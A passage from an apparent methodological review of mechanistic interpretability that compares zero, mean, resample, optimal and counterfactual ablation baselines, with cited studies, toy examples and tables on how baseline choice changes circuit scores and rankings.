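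At the other extreme, a component with a completely flat response scores 0 under every baseline, so no component can rank below it.

In a real network, a researcher could compare one head's optimal gap, the lowest score that any total ablation can give it, with the highest score that any permitted replacement gives another head. If the first number is larger, the first head ranks higher under every total ablation that uses permitted values. This is a demanding test. Li and Janson found a ninefold difference between typical zero-ablation and optimal gaps, so if zero is a permitted replacement, a head would need an optimal gap more than nine times a typical component's to be sure of ranking above it.

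## How far baselines disagree in experiments

In 2024, Miller and colleagues re-tested the circuit of 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had found for the indirect object task, changing parts of the procedure to see how the score moved. It was one of the first systematic demonstrations that a published circuit's score depends on how researchers test it. The score is called the logit difference recovered:

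100 × (average logit difference with only the circuit intact) / (average logit difference of the full model).

Wang and colleagues had reported 87%, so the circuit alone gave the right name a logit lead of about 3.1, compared with 3.56 for the full model. They computed their three-name averages from about seven prompts per template.

The score was lower when Miller and colleagues replaced activations with ones from single three-name prompts than when they used averages. The difference was statistically significant when they overwrote whole heads, but not when they cut individual connections between components. With averages, the score rose steadily as they averaged over more prompts.

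These results are consistent, because an average over one prompt is a resampled activation, and adding prompts brings the average closer to the true mean. If the readout were linear, resampling from many donors would give the same average logit difference as using the mean, so the gap must come from nonlinear steps in the model. One candidate is LayerNorm, which scales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer. Single activations vary more than averages, so they would add more to the stream's size before scaling, and LayerNorm would then shrink the circuit's signal more.

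Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by overwriting heads, which leaves any unlisted connections between the circuit's own heads in place. When Miller and colleagues kept only the listed connections, at the listed token positions, the median score rose to well over 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. The connections they cut must therefore, on balance, have worked against the right name. Miller and colleagues found the result concerning because this version of the test matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis most closely.

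Even the order of the arithmetic changed the score. Suppose the logit difference between the right and wrong names is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another for the full model, and 3 and 2 for the circuit alone. Averaging the differences first gives 2.5 for both, a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the differences first, and the other order gave substantially higher scores on the real task.

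Scores for individual prompts also varied widely around the average. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Prompts that mention the correct name second, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John", scored higher than those that mention it first.

### The same components in both kinds of test

The re-test used only keep-only tests. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) ran both a removal test and a keep-only test on the same components, using three baselines. Oskin trained a model with the GPT-2 small architecture and counted each MLP neuron and each number in an attention head's vector as a component, which gives 46,080 components. For each predicted token, the method selects the components that account for most of the token's net score, typically a few dozen. The table shows how often the prediction changed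 without those components and how often it stayed the same with only those components.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal test: prediction changed | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Keep-only test: prediction survived | 33% | 5% | 3% |

In the removal test, switching among the three baselines changed the result by at most seven percentage points. Oskin estimates that a percentage near 50% measured on 150 predictions has a margin of error of eight points either way, so a seven-point gap could be sampling noise at that sample size. In the keep-only test, results from the same three baselines differed by a factor of eleven.

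Oskin attributes the high keep-only score for zero to the contributions that count against the predicted token. In a typical prediction, these add up to twenty times the net total. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes them, so the token can score higher than it does in the intact model.

For example, suppose the circuit gives the predicted token a lead of 5 over its nearest rival, and the other components change that lead by −2, −4 or −6, equally often across inputs. On an input where they change it by −2, the intact model's lead is 3. Replacing the other components' contributions with zeros gives a lead of 5, and replacing them with their means gives a lead of 1. Resampling them from other inputs gives a lead of 3, 1 or −1, so the rival scores higher a third of the time.

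The circuit may not be responsible for all of the 33%. In a related test on 150 predictions, Oskin zeroed every component at the position where the model makes its prediction, leaving only the embedding of the current token. The model still produced the same next token 12% of the time.

The baseline matters less in a removal test partly because the test overwrites far fewer components than a keep-only test. With a linear readout, switching the baseline from zero to the mean changes the output by the sum of the overwritten components' mean contributions. If every component contributed −0.001 on average, the switch would change the output by −0.05 in a removal test that overwrites 50 components and by about −46 in a keep-only test that overwrites the other 46,030. Real means have different signs and partly cancel, but their sum can still be much larger in a keep-only test because it includes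 far more components.

Their sum can help a prediction as well as hurt it, so zero doesn't always favour the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, for example, the larger models did far worse with zeros than with means. Researchers therefore can't correct for the baseline by assuming that zero always inflates scores.

Oskin also searched for small sets of components that could reproduce a prediction with everything else at that position zeroed. The typical set had eight components, and eight random components never reproduced the token in 115 predictions. To check that the result didn't depend on zeroing, Oskin ran a simpler search with two baselines, zero and a fixed linear function of each layer's input that imitates the layer's routine output. The typical set had 16 components with zeros and 18 with the linear function.

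This is good evidence that small sufficient sets exist under both baselines. It is weaker evidence that any particular set is sufficient under both, because many predictions have several sufficient sets and a search can find a different one for each baseline. When Oskin started the main search from a random set of components instead of the usual one, a fifth of the resulting pairs of sets shared no components.

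### Removal tests across tasks and models

Removal tests with different baselines also agree fairly well on larger models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* studied circuits for six tasks, including addition, the indirect object task and science questions, in five models with roughly two to four billion parameters. The main experiments set each circuit's components to zero. A repeat instead replaced the components with their averages over altered prompts, calculated separately for each token position.

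The paper defines a circuit's necessity as the extra accuracy lost from removing the circuit instead of a random set of the same size and type, divided by the model's normal accuracy. Its specificity gap is how many more points of accuracy a task loses without its own circuit than without another task's circuit. The table gives averages over all models and tasks. EAP-IG and RelP find circuits by using gradients to estimate each component's importance.

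| Circuits | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The paper's main conclusion holds whether the baseline is zero or the mean. Circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers matter about as much to other tasks as to their own, while circuits made of neurons matter mostly to their own task. The method used to find the circuit mattered much more than the baseline. For heads and MLP layers, switching from EAP-IG to RelP cut necessity from 0.56 to 0.11, while switching the baseline from zero to the mean changed it by only 0.03.

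The two baselines also largely agreed on which ablations did the most damage. Across 180 combinations of model, ablated circuit and tested task, the accuracy drops under the two baselines had a correlation of 0.97 for heads and MLP layers with both EAP-IG and RelP. For neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP.

Changing the baseline moved individual results more than the averages, so a study of only one model could have reported noticeably different numbers. With RelP, switching from zeros to means lowered the necessity of neuron circuits in Llama-3.2-3B Instruct from 0.49 to 0.36 and raised their specificity gap in Gemma 2 2B from 17.9 to 29.3 points.

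Some of the agreement for heads and MLP layers may come from the size of the intervention. In Gemma 2 2B, the typical addition circuit that EAP-IG found for a single prompt included about 24 of the model's 26 MLP layers. Almost any replacement for that many layers would ruin the model's answers, and accuracy can't fall below zero, so two baselines can agree even if one disturbs the model much more than the other.

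This objection applies less to the neuron results in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which studied six much larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The paper used 46 tasks to test whether the models have separate neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, it selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest estimated importance, then replaced their activations with ones from an altered version of the prompt.

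Accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which the model ranks the right answer above the wrong one for both the original and the altered prompt. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing one task's neurons cut accuracy by an average of 24.0 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.1 points in other domains. Across all six models, the drops were 18 to 26 points within the same domain and 2 to 4 points in other domains.

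Han and colleagues report similar results with mean and zero ablation. This agreement isn't surprising, because the contrast in Qwen2.5-32B is so large that a baseline would have to change the relative effects more than elevenfold to reverse it. The agreement supports the claim that the neurons are specialised, but it is weak evidence about whether the three baselines would agree when comparing two neurons of similar importance.

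Both studies selected their components using activations from altered prompts and changed the baseline only when testing them. They therefore show that circuits found with one baseline still matter when tested with another, but not that a search based on zeros or means would have found the same circuits.

### Using the disagreement as a measurement

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) use the difference between two baselines to classify what a component does. They compare the damage from swapping the component's activation with the damage from setting it to zero. If a component carries information about the answer, they expect the wrong information to do more harm than none. They therefore call a component a content channel if swapping does more harm, and a substrate if zeroing does, meaning that later computation needs the substrate's output but depends less on its content.

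For each prompt, they measure the right answer's lead over a chosen wrong answer. Each intervention's score is

(average squared change in the lead) / (2 × variance of the lead),

and the component's classification depends on the sign of the swap score minus the zero score. The donor for each swap is one of the ten prompts most similar to the original in the size of the lead and in how much each layer contributes to it.

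In a test of factual recall, GPT-2 small completed "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo" without any intervention. When Guo and colleagues replaced the first MLP layer's output at the last token with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell from first to 95th among the model's predictions. Across 500 pairs of prompts, swapping this layer's output scored 2.31 times as high as zeroing it, a difference of 0.103. The layer ranked first among the model's 24 attention and MLP layers when outputs were swapped, but ninth when they were zeroed.

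The choice of donor also changed the size of the effect. The first MLP layer's swap score was 0.081 when the donor differed only in subject, and 0.214 when it also differed in the kind of fact requested. This suggests that at the last token the layer mainly carries information about the kind of fact requested, such as a citizenship or an owner.

On the indirect object task, the same layer had a negative difference, and two late attention layers were the clearest content channels. Guo and colleagues conclude that the classification describes only a component's role in a particular task.

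But the classification also depends on where the model stores its constants. For a linear readout with randomly drawn donors, swapping gives 2σ² and zeroing gives σ² + μ², leaving out the divisor both scores share, so swapping minus zeroing is σ² − μ². Component A contributes 9 or 11, so its difference is 1 − 100 = −99 and it counts as a substrate. If we move its constant of 10 downstream, the difference becomes 1 and A counts as a content channel, although the network's outputs haven't changed.

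Guo and colleagues acknowledge that zero is only one way of deleting a component's output, and repeat the comparison with the mean. The difference for the first MLP layer is still positive, at 0.067. This check is fairly easy to pass. In the linear case with random donors, swapping always scores twice as high as the mean, so every component that varies would look like a content channel. Their matched donors make the check somewhat harder. If the original and donor activations have correlation ρ, the swap score is 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is below the mean's score of σ² when ρ is above one half.

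By these figures, mean ablation also did more damage to this layer than zero ablation, with a score of about 0.11 compared with 0.08. That couldn't happen if the readout were linear and the mean were taken over the same prompts, so the layer's effect on the answer is probably quite nonlinear.

A keep-only test gives separate evidence that swapping identifies useful layers. Guo and colleagues kept only the two layers that their swapping method ranked highest for factual recall and zeroed the other 22. The model still gave the right answer 70.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% when they kept the two layers that zero ablation ranked highest. So even in a test that uses zeros, a ranking made with another baseline can do better than the zero-ablation ranking.

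### Direction, ranking and size

Two baselines can agree on direction (whether the components matter at all) but disagree on which components matter most or how large the effects are. The table sorts the results by these kinds of agreement.

| | Direction | Ranking | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal tests | Zero, mean and replacement from other prompts usually agree | Zero and mean agree closely on groups of components, but swapping can move one layer from ninth to first | Averages are often close, but individual results can differ by a third or more |
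| Keep-only tests | Mixed: in Oskin's test the circuit usually fails with all three baselines, but in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* models that fail with zeros partly succeed with means | Few direct comparisons | Results can differ by a factor of ten or more |

Two baselines can rank ablations the same way and still disagree about how much damage each one does. If zero ablation always did nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, which is the typical ratio in GPT-2 small, their scores would still be perfectly correlated. So a correlation of 0.97 is good evidence about which ablations do more damage, but it is no evidence about how much of that damage comes from the lost information.

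### What agreement is evidence for

When several baselines give the same result, a critic can no longer attribute it to a peculiarity of zero or of the mean. The agreement doesn't show that any of the baselines is correct.

Agreement between baselines is limited evidence partly because the baselines aren't independent. Resampled activations average to the mean, so mean and resample ablation share the same constant part. In Oskin's keep-only test, they gave 5% and 3% while zero ablation gave 33%, but the two low results shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence against zero ablation. And when a component's mean activation is close to zero, zero and mean ablation are nearly the same intervention, so their agreement provides almost no evidence.

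Baselines can also agree on a misleading answer. In the example from *Causal scrubbing*, M3 is a backup for M2, and every baseline gives M3 a score of 0 while M2 is working. A researcher who concluded that M3 couldn't perform the task would be wrong, and trying more baselines wouldn't reveal the mistake.

When baselines agree, researchers may not need to find a privileged one. Celsius and Fahrenheit always agree on which of two rooms is warmer, but this doesn't show that either scale has the correct zero. Similarly, if neuron circuits are more specific than circuits of heads and MLP layers under both the zero and mean baselines, a researcher can accept that comparison without choosing between the baselines.

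Disagreement between baselines is equally weak evidence that no baseline is correct. Keeping Oskin's circuit and zeroing the rest tests whether the circuit can produce the token when nothing opposes it. Resampling the rest tests whether it can do so against the activity that another input would produce. A circuit could easily pass the first test and fail the second, so 33% and 3% can both be accurate.

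## Whether the replacement must be a state the model can reach

When Oskin zeroed nearly everything outside a circuit, the model almost certainly entered an off-distribution state, meaning an internal state that no ordinary input would produce. Training adjusts a model's weights using only the states that training inputs produce, so the model's response to any other state is a by-product of that training. An effect measured in such a state may reveal nothing about how the model normally works. Some researchers therefore want a baseline to keep the model within states it can reach.

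The requirement that the replacement be a state the model can reach doesn't suit every question. A model with a deleted head is in an unusual state whenever it runs, so someone planning the deletion has to test that state, as does an engineer who wants to know whether switching off a component fixes a fault. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, accept that unusual states may not matter for a claim that certain activations are enough to control a behaviour, but they do matter for a claim about the mechanism the model ordinarily uses.

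For claims about the ordinary mechanism, "reachable" could mean any of three things:

1. The replacement value occurs on some ordinary input.
2. It occurs together with the activations that the researcher leaves in place.
3. The states it leads to in later layers occur.

If the second condition holds for everything that later layers read, the third also holds, because those layers do the same calculation on the same numbers. But the third can hold without the other two. For example, suppose component A usually contributes 9 or 11, and later layers depend only on whether that contribution is above 5. Replacing it with the mean, 10, still leads to ordinary later states.

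### Two heads that always agree

An ordinary value can also lead to extraordinary states. Suppose heads H and K each output 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, and always match. The network's output is

(H + K)/2 + (H − K)².

The second term is zero on every ordinary input, so it added no error for training to correct. Resampling H makes the heads disagree half the time. When they disagree, the output is 4 instead of 1 or −1. The table gives the average squared change in the output, with and without the second term.

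| | Heads agree | With (H − K)² | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample H alone | half the time | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Resample both from one donor | always | 2 | 2 |

Resampling gives H only ordinary values, yet most of the 8.5 comes from a term that has no effect in normal operation. Using the same donor for both heads, as causal scrubbing does for some components, avoids this. But it tests whether the model uses the bit that both heads carry, not whether it uses H.

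One of those claims can be true when another is false. Imagine three networks whose heads H and K agree on every ordinary input. The first network outputs H, the second outputs K and the third outputs their average, so all three give identical answers on those inputs. Resampling both heads from one donor gives a score of 2 in each network. Resampling H alone gives 2, 0 and 0.5, which correctly shows how much each network relies on H. The networks differ in this reliance because they are wired differently, but an intervention on the heads can reveal the difference only by making H and K disagree. No ordinary input does that, so a ban on unreachable states would rule out the intervention that works.

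### Exact reachability is too strict

In a real network, the second requirement would rule out every ablation of a single component that changes anything. A component's activation is a fixed function of what the component reads, so no input to the model can change the activation while leaving what the component reads the same. A researcher could meet the requirement by replacing the whole residual stream at that depth, at every position, with the donor's. But the later layers would then compute the model's usual output for the donor, and the researcher would learn nothing about any particular component.

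An altered state could still count as reachable if its running sum matched one from another prompt, since later layers read only that sum. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) shows that an exact match has probability zero for steering, which adds a chosen vector to the stream. The possible prompts are countable, so they produce only countably many states in a continuous space. The result also depends on standard assumptions about how a model's weights are initialized and trained. It doesn't account for rounding or cover ablation, though replacing a state with zero or the mean seems no more likely to produce an exact match. Nor does it establish how close a steered state comes to an ordinary one.

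A usable requirement therefore has to be about closeness, which favors matched counterfactuals. Li and Janson think researchers use them widely mainly because two prompts that share most of their tokens put little conflicting information into the run.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured a related effect by patching a component in both directions, into the original run and into the altered one. In each patched run, the component's value comes from one input while the rest of the model runs on the other. In the two-head example, the output in the original run is 3 lower when H is 1 than when H is −1 (1 rather than 4), but in the altered run it is 5 higher (4 rather than −1).

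They prove that the gap between the two results can't exceed the product of three quantities: how far the component's activation moves between the prompts, how far everything that bypasses it moves, and how sharply the later computation curves. In GPT-2 small, the two directions gave almost identical rankings of attention heads when the prompts differed only in grammatical number (rank correlation 0.996). On the indirect object task, the correlation was 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three new ones.

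This supports using close pairs, but the gap doesn't measure how unreachable a state is. A component that matters only when another is active produces a gap even if all four on/off combinations of the two are common in ordinary text.

### How far interventions stray

The main study of this problem, *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* by Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), starts with geometry. Suppose a model's ordinary activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They prove that mixing coordinates this way always produces an ordinary activation only if values that occur separately also occur in every combination. The two heads fail this condition because only two of their four combinations ever occur.

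They then tested three methods on language models:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions.
- Sparse autoencoder reconstruction replaces an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions carry a variable and swaps only that part of the activation between inputs.

Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. They measured the distance between altered and ordinary activations and, as a reference, the distance between two sets of ordinary activations. All three methods produced larger distances than the reference.

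This is good evidence that interventions commonly produce states outside the model's ordinary distribution. The study didn't measure zero, mean or resample ablation of components, so we can't use it to rank those baselines. Grant and colleagues also caution that divergence alone doesn't make a method's conclusions wrong.

### Harmless and harmful departures

A departure from the states a model can reach is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect later computation. Formally, adding a vector v is harmless to a function ψ if ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every relevant activation x. But a change that doesn't affect the final output can still alter the steps in between, so it could mislead someone making a claim about those steps. Someone might also make such a change on purpose, to check that it doesn't affect later layers.

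Harmful departures, which Grant and colleagues call pernicious, take two forms. An intervention can activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. It can also cause a dormant change, which has no visible effect in the contexts the researcher tests but alters the output in others.

One example of a hidden pathway is a small network that assigns an input to class A if three later units sum to more than zero. Each class has two kinds of activation. To turn a B into an A, the intervention adds the difference between the class averages.

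| Activation | Later units | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, after the addition | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, after the addition | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The network classifies both altered activations as A, but it does so for the first only because of the third unit, which is inactive on every ordinary input. A researcher who looked only at the output would think the intervention had reproduced how the network normally recognises an A.

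Grant and colleagues then move each altered activation to the nearest point between the two ordinary A activations. The sum drops to zero, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the ordinary distribution. The check is weaker than it looks because the nearest point is the average of the two A activations, which never occurs and which the network doesn't classify as an A either. The check also rejects the second altered activation, although its later units match those of an ordinary A exactly. That activation fails the first requirement but passes the third, which matters more for a claim about what later layers do.

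### Reducing the distance

Their proposed remedy adds a penalty to DAS training. For each intervention, they average ordinary activations that already have the variable values the intervention should produce, then penalise the distance between the altered activation and that average. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering accuracy.

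They also replaced the usual training objective with a modified penalty in an artificial task with ten classes. The distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the share of interventions that gave the intended answer rose from 99.7% to 99.9%. When they applied what DAS had learned to unfamiliar classes, runs with less divergence were more accurate. Divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy across 30 runs, but a reduction of 0.025 would predict a gain of less than one percentage point.

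Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to identify harmful departures. Their target is an average, so it may itself be a value that never occurs.

### Distance is a poor warning sign

Liu and Chen tested whether distance identifies the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers didn't change. Liu and Chen then tried to change answers, such as from "he" to "she", and switched the pathways off to see which successes had depended on them.

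On the pronoun task, distance from ordinary activations was a poor warning sign for these false successes. Two standard distance measures ranked a false success as further away than a genuine one only 21–46% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the answer through a hidden pathway, while a genuine success often takes a larger change.

Their own test limits each neuron in later layers to its range on ordinary inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of that answer's lead disappears. The test ranked false successes above genuine ones 82–100% of the time when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, it did so 39–70% of the time in the three larger models. The problem with the two heads therefore recurs in later layers, where each value can be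 ordinary even though the combination is new.

In the models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their usual range. This is reassuring about pathways the test can detect, but the same criterion detected no more than 2.6% of the false successes that used unusual combinations of ordinary values.

Searching for an intervention by gradient descent made this problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with pathways that pushed neurons out of range, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. They didn't test optimal ablation, but the constants it finds by gradient descent could plausibly rely on a hidden pathway in the same way.

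These results count against simple rules such as the one in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models. The rule flags an activation more than two standard deviations from its usual distribution, then labels it pernicious if patching it changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference. But a researcher would also expect a large effect from patching an important component, so the rule can't distinguish a pernicious activation from an important component. It also wouldn't detect a dormant change, which has no effect in the context tested.

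Comparing effects at different places is more informative. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) intervened at two adjacent token positions in Gemma 3. The interventions moved the activations a similar distance from their original values but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence. This counts against the idea that any disturbance of that size would change the stated confidence. It doesn't rule out a hidden pathway at one of the positions, because later layers can respond differently to changes of the same size in different directions.

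### More than one baseline remains

The first requirement rules out zero for most heads, added noise, and any mean or optimal constant that never occurs. It permits resampling, matched counterfactuals, and even a constant copied from one ordinary input. If the second requirement must hold exactly, it excludes every effective ablation of a single component. Otherwise, what it excludes depends on the chosen distance and threshold. The third can't exclude a type of baseline in advance, because it depends on how later layers respond to each replacement.

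Even when a set of replacements meets all three requirements, the scores can differ widely. Suppose heads H and K still always match, but now output 1 on 90% of inputs and −1 on the rest. A researcher who wants to know how much the model uses the heads' shared bit could replace both heads in any of the following ways.

| Replacement for both heads | Average squared change |
|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.4 |
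| The values from one random donor | 0.72 |
| Always −1 | 3.6 |

The heads agree in every case, and the network enters only states that it produces on ordinary inputs. The highest score is still nine times the lowest, because the replacements weight the two ordinary states differently.

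## Whether a precise question leaves one correct baseline

Two heads that always agree can score 0.4, 0.72 or 3.6, even when every replacement keeps the network in states it can reach. One response is that "how much does the network use these heads?" is too vague to have a single answer, and that a more precise question would have only one correct baseline.

On the forum where Miller and colleagues had summarised their work, a commenter recommended zero ablation for rebuilding a behaviour from scratch and the most harmful replacement for studying worst cases, and wrote that "if you ask the question clearly enough, there's a correct kind of ablation". Miller and colleagues agreed, and replied that this was what they had meant by "the ablation determines the task". Yet they warn in both the post and the paper that "there often isn't a clearly correct methodology", and in the post they give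 the choice between mean and resample ablation as an example.

These statements are compatible. Researchers often start with only a set of prompts and a proposed circuit, so the task is partly undefined until they choose an ablation. But even if each ablation defines one task, several ablations could suit the same task.

The two sides disagreed about whether the mean is only a stand-in for resampling, and also about token positions. The commenter wanted to treat choosing the positions as part of choosing a reference distribution. Miller and colleagues disagreed, because a circuit's positions specify where in the text each of its connections exists. So people can accept the general principle and still not know which baseline follows from it.

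### A transformer compiled from a program

The clearest case for the principle comes from the tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues used to compare zero ablation with resampling. The tool Tracr compiled the transformer's weights from a short program that outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are x's. For the text "xaxx", it outputs 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4.

An MLP layer marks the x's, and an attention head averages the marks over the positions up to the current one. To do this, the head needs the order of the positions, which it gets through a direct connection from the input. The model uses nothing else from that connection.

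The connection therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which preserves it.

The study that introduced ACDC used zero ablation to define the "ground truth" circuit, which included this connection. But the three search methods it tested all used resampling or an approximation to it, so they seemed to perform poorly. When Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit using resample ablation, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

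They had also changed two of the methods to test individual connections instead of whole components, so the improvement in those two had more than one possible cause. ACDC already tested connections, so its result is the clearest evidence that the mismatch in baselines mattered.

The example supports the commenter's view. The question "Which connections are in the circuit?" has no definite answer until it is made more precise, as in "What does the model need to compute the proportion?" or "Which connections carry information that differs between texts?"

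However, whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether the replacement preserves position, not on the name of the baseline. Resampling would also disrupt the head if the replacement came from a different position in another text, and so would an average pooled over all positions.

### Four questions

The table applies the principle to four questions that researchers commonly ask about a component.

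| Question | Baseline | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| What would someone rebuilding the behaviour from scratch need? | Zero, if the builder can only keep or delete components | Which components store the constants |
| Does the component's variation within the task affect the output? | Resample | The task's inputs, the donors, and whether components share a donor |
| How well could the model do without the component? | The least harmful constant | The inputs, the loss, and what else is missing |
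| Why did the model give this answer rather than that one? | Matched counterfactual | The pair of prompts, the direction, and which positions correspond |

**Rebuilding from scratch.** The word "rebuild" is ambiguous about what one starts with. The commenter recommended zero, assuming that one starts with nothing. *Thinking Sparks!* notes that researchers often prefer means or matched counterfactuals when reconstructing a minimal circuit on tightly controlled prompts. Someone reconstructing a circuit usually takes whatever the prompts have in common as given. The two recommendations conflict only if they assume the same starting point. Even if one starts with nothing, component A's score still depends on where the network stores its constant.

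**Variation within the task.** For a yes-or-no question, more than one baseline can be correct. Suppose a researcher asks whether the output depends on A contributing 9 rather than 11. She can answer this by randomly resampling A's contribution, always replacing it with 9, or always swapping 9 and 11. All three methods give a score of 0 if the output is the same for both values and a positive score otherwise, so they lead to the same answer.

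The question "How much of the output's variance comes from A's variation?" also has one correct answer, which is the variance of the output as A takes its ordinary values with everything else fixed. Neither mean nor resample ablation gives this variance directly in every case.

| Readout | Variance due to A | Mean ablation score | Resample score | Half the resample score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
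| Squared, (a − 10)² | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only dividing the resample score by two gives the right value for both readouts. A precise question therefore determines a quantity, but the researcher still has to work out which procedure measures it.

**Doing without the component.** Li and Janson's question, how well the model could do without the component, comes closest to determining a baseline, because no total ablation does less damage than the best constant. But the answer depends on whether the model's weights can change. Li and Janson keep them fixed, while an engineer who plans to retrain the model after removing the component would want to know how well it could do after retraining.

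Asking why a model gave one answer rather than another may still leave a choice of replacement activations, even with a matched pair of prompts. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D. In one experiment, they altered the prompt by swapping the text of the right option with that of another, so the right answer moved to a different label. They then ran the model on the altered prompt and inserted activations from the original prompt, taken from the line break after each of the two swapped options.

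If "white" is option A in the original prompt and option C in the altered one, the activation recorded after "white" in the original could be inserted into the altered prompt after option C, which has the same text, or after option A, which has the same label. The table shows how much of the original answer's score each choice restored, with 1 meaning full restoration. Wong and colleagues replaced either the whole activation or only its component along one direction, which they had trained to indicate whether an option is correct.

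| Activations matched by | Llama-3.2 3B, whole | Llama-3.2 3B, one direction | Qwen3 8B, whole | Qwen3 8B, one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.70 | −0.28 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Label | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.38 |

With the same prompts and the same contrast between answers, matching by text restored much more of the Llama model's answer when the whole activation was replaced, but matching by label restored much more when only one direction was replaced. A researcher can choose between them by asking whether the relevant information moves with the text or stays with the label, which is a different question from "Why A rather than C?"

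These examples favour a weaker version of the commenter's claim. A precise question can have one correct answer, but making it precise enough often means specifying details that researchers would normally consider part of the method. If the question specifies too much, the claim becomes trivial. For example, "What happens if I replace A with zero?" has only one correct baseline because the question names it.

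### The same baseline at different doses

Even a fixed replacement value can amount to different interventions on different inputs. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure this using pairs of prompts, such as a true statement and a false one. For each pair, they take the midpoint between the component's two activations and define the dose of a replacement as

(replacement − midpoint) / (actual activation − midpoint).

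A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 replaces it with the activation from the other prompt. The table shows the formula's results for components A and B.

| Component's contribution | Zero | Mean | Value from the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 11, with 9 on the other prompt | −10 | 0 | −1 |
| A: 9, with 11 on the other prompt | 10 | 0 | −1 |
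| B: 2, with −2 on the other prompt | 0 | 0 | −1 |

For B, zero ablation only removes the difference between the prompts. For A, it magnifies the difference tenfold on both prompts and also reverses it on one. A researcher asking why the two prompts get different answers would learn little from averaging A's results over the two prompts.

Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose given to one or two neurons that carry about half of the true-or-false signal in each of four language models, and measured how much components in later layers contributed to the right verdict. One later neuron in Gemma 2 9B contributed −2.1 in the ordinary run and 3.9 at a large negative dose. A single ablation could make it look as if this neuron had switched on to repair the damage.

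Between doses of 1 and −1, the later components' contributions changed almost linearly. Lines fitted at 1, 0 and −1 explained 65–91% of the variation at the doses halfway between them, depending on the model. Within that range, a researcher can report the slope instead of choosing a single dose. Beyond −1 the response levelled off, so the slope doesn't predict the effect of a zero ablation that falls far outside the range. The researcher must also still choose a pair of prompts.

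### What a report should state

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the experiments behind them. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the experiments supported. An example is describing a set of components as "the" circuit after a patching test. Joshi and colleagues judged the claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", which researchers may use loosely, so a claim's wording may be stronger than its intended meaning. Most of the papers didn't state the causal quantity they estimated.

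A report can avoid much of this ambiguity by stating the component, inputs, replacement, positions, direction, set of ablated components and metric. The table does this for component A with the linear readout.

| Item | Entry for component A |
|---|---|
| Component | A's whole contribution to the output, including its constant of 10 |
| Inputs | Task prompts on which A contributes 9 and 11 equally often |
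| Replacement and source | A's contribution on another prompt drawn at random from the same set, with repeats allowed |
| Positions | The last token of both prompts |
| Direction | From the donor prompt into the ordinary run |
| Set ablated | A only; later components recompute their activations |
| Metric | Average squared change in the output |

The result could then read:

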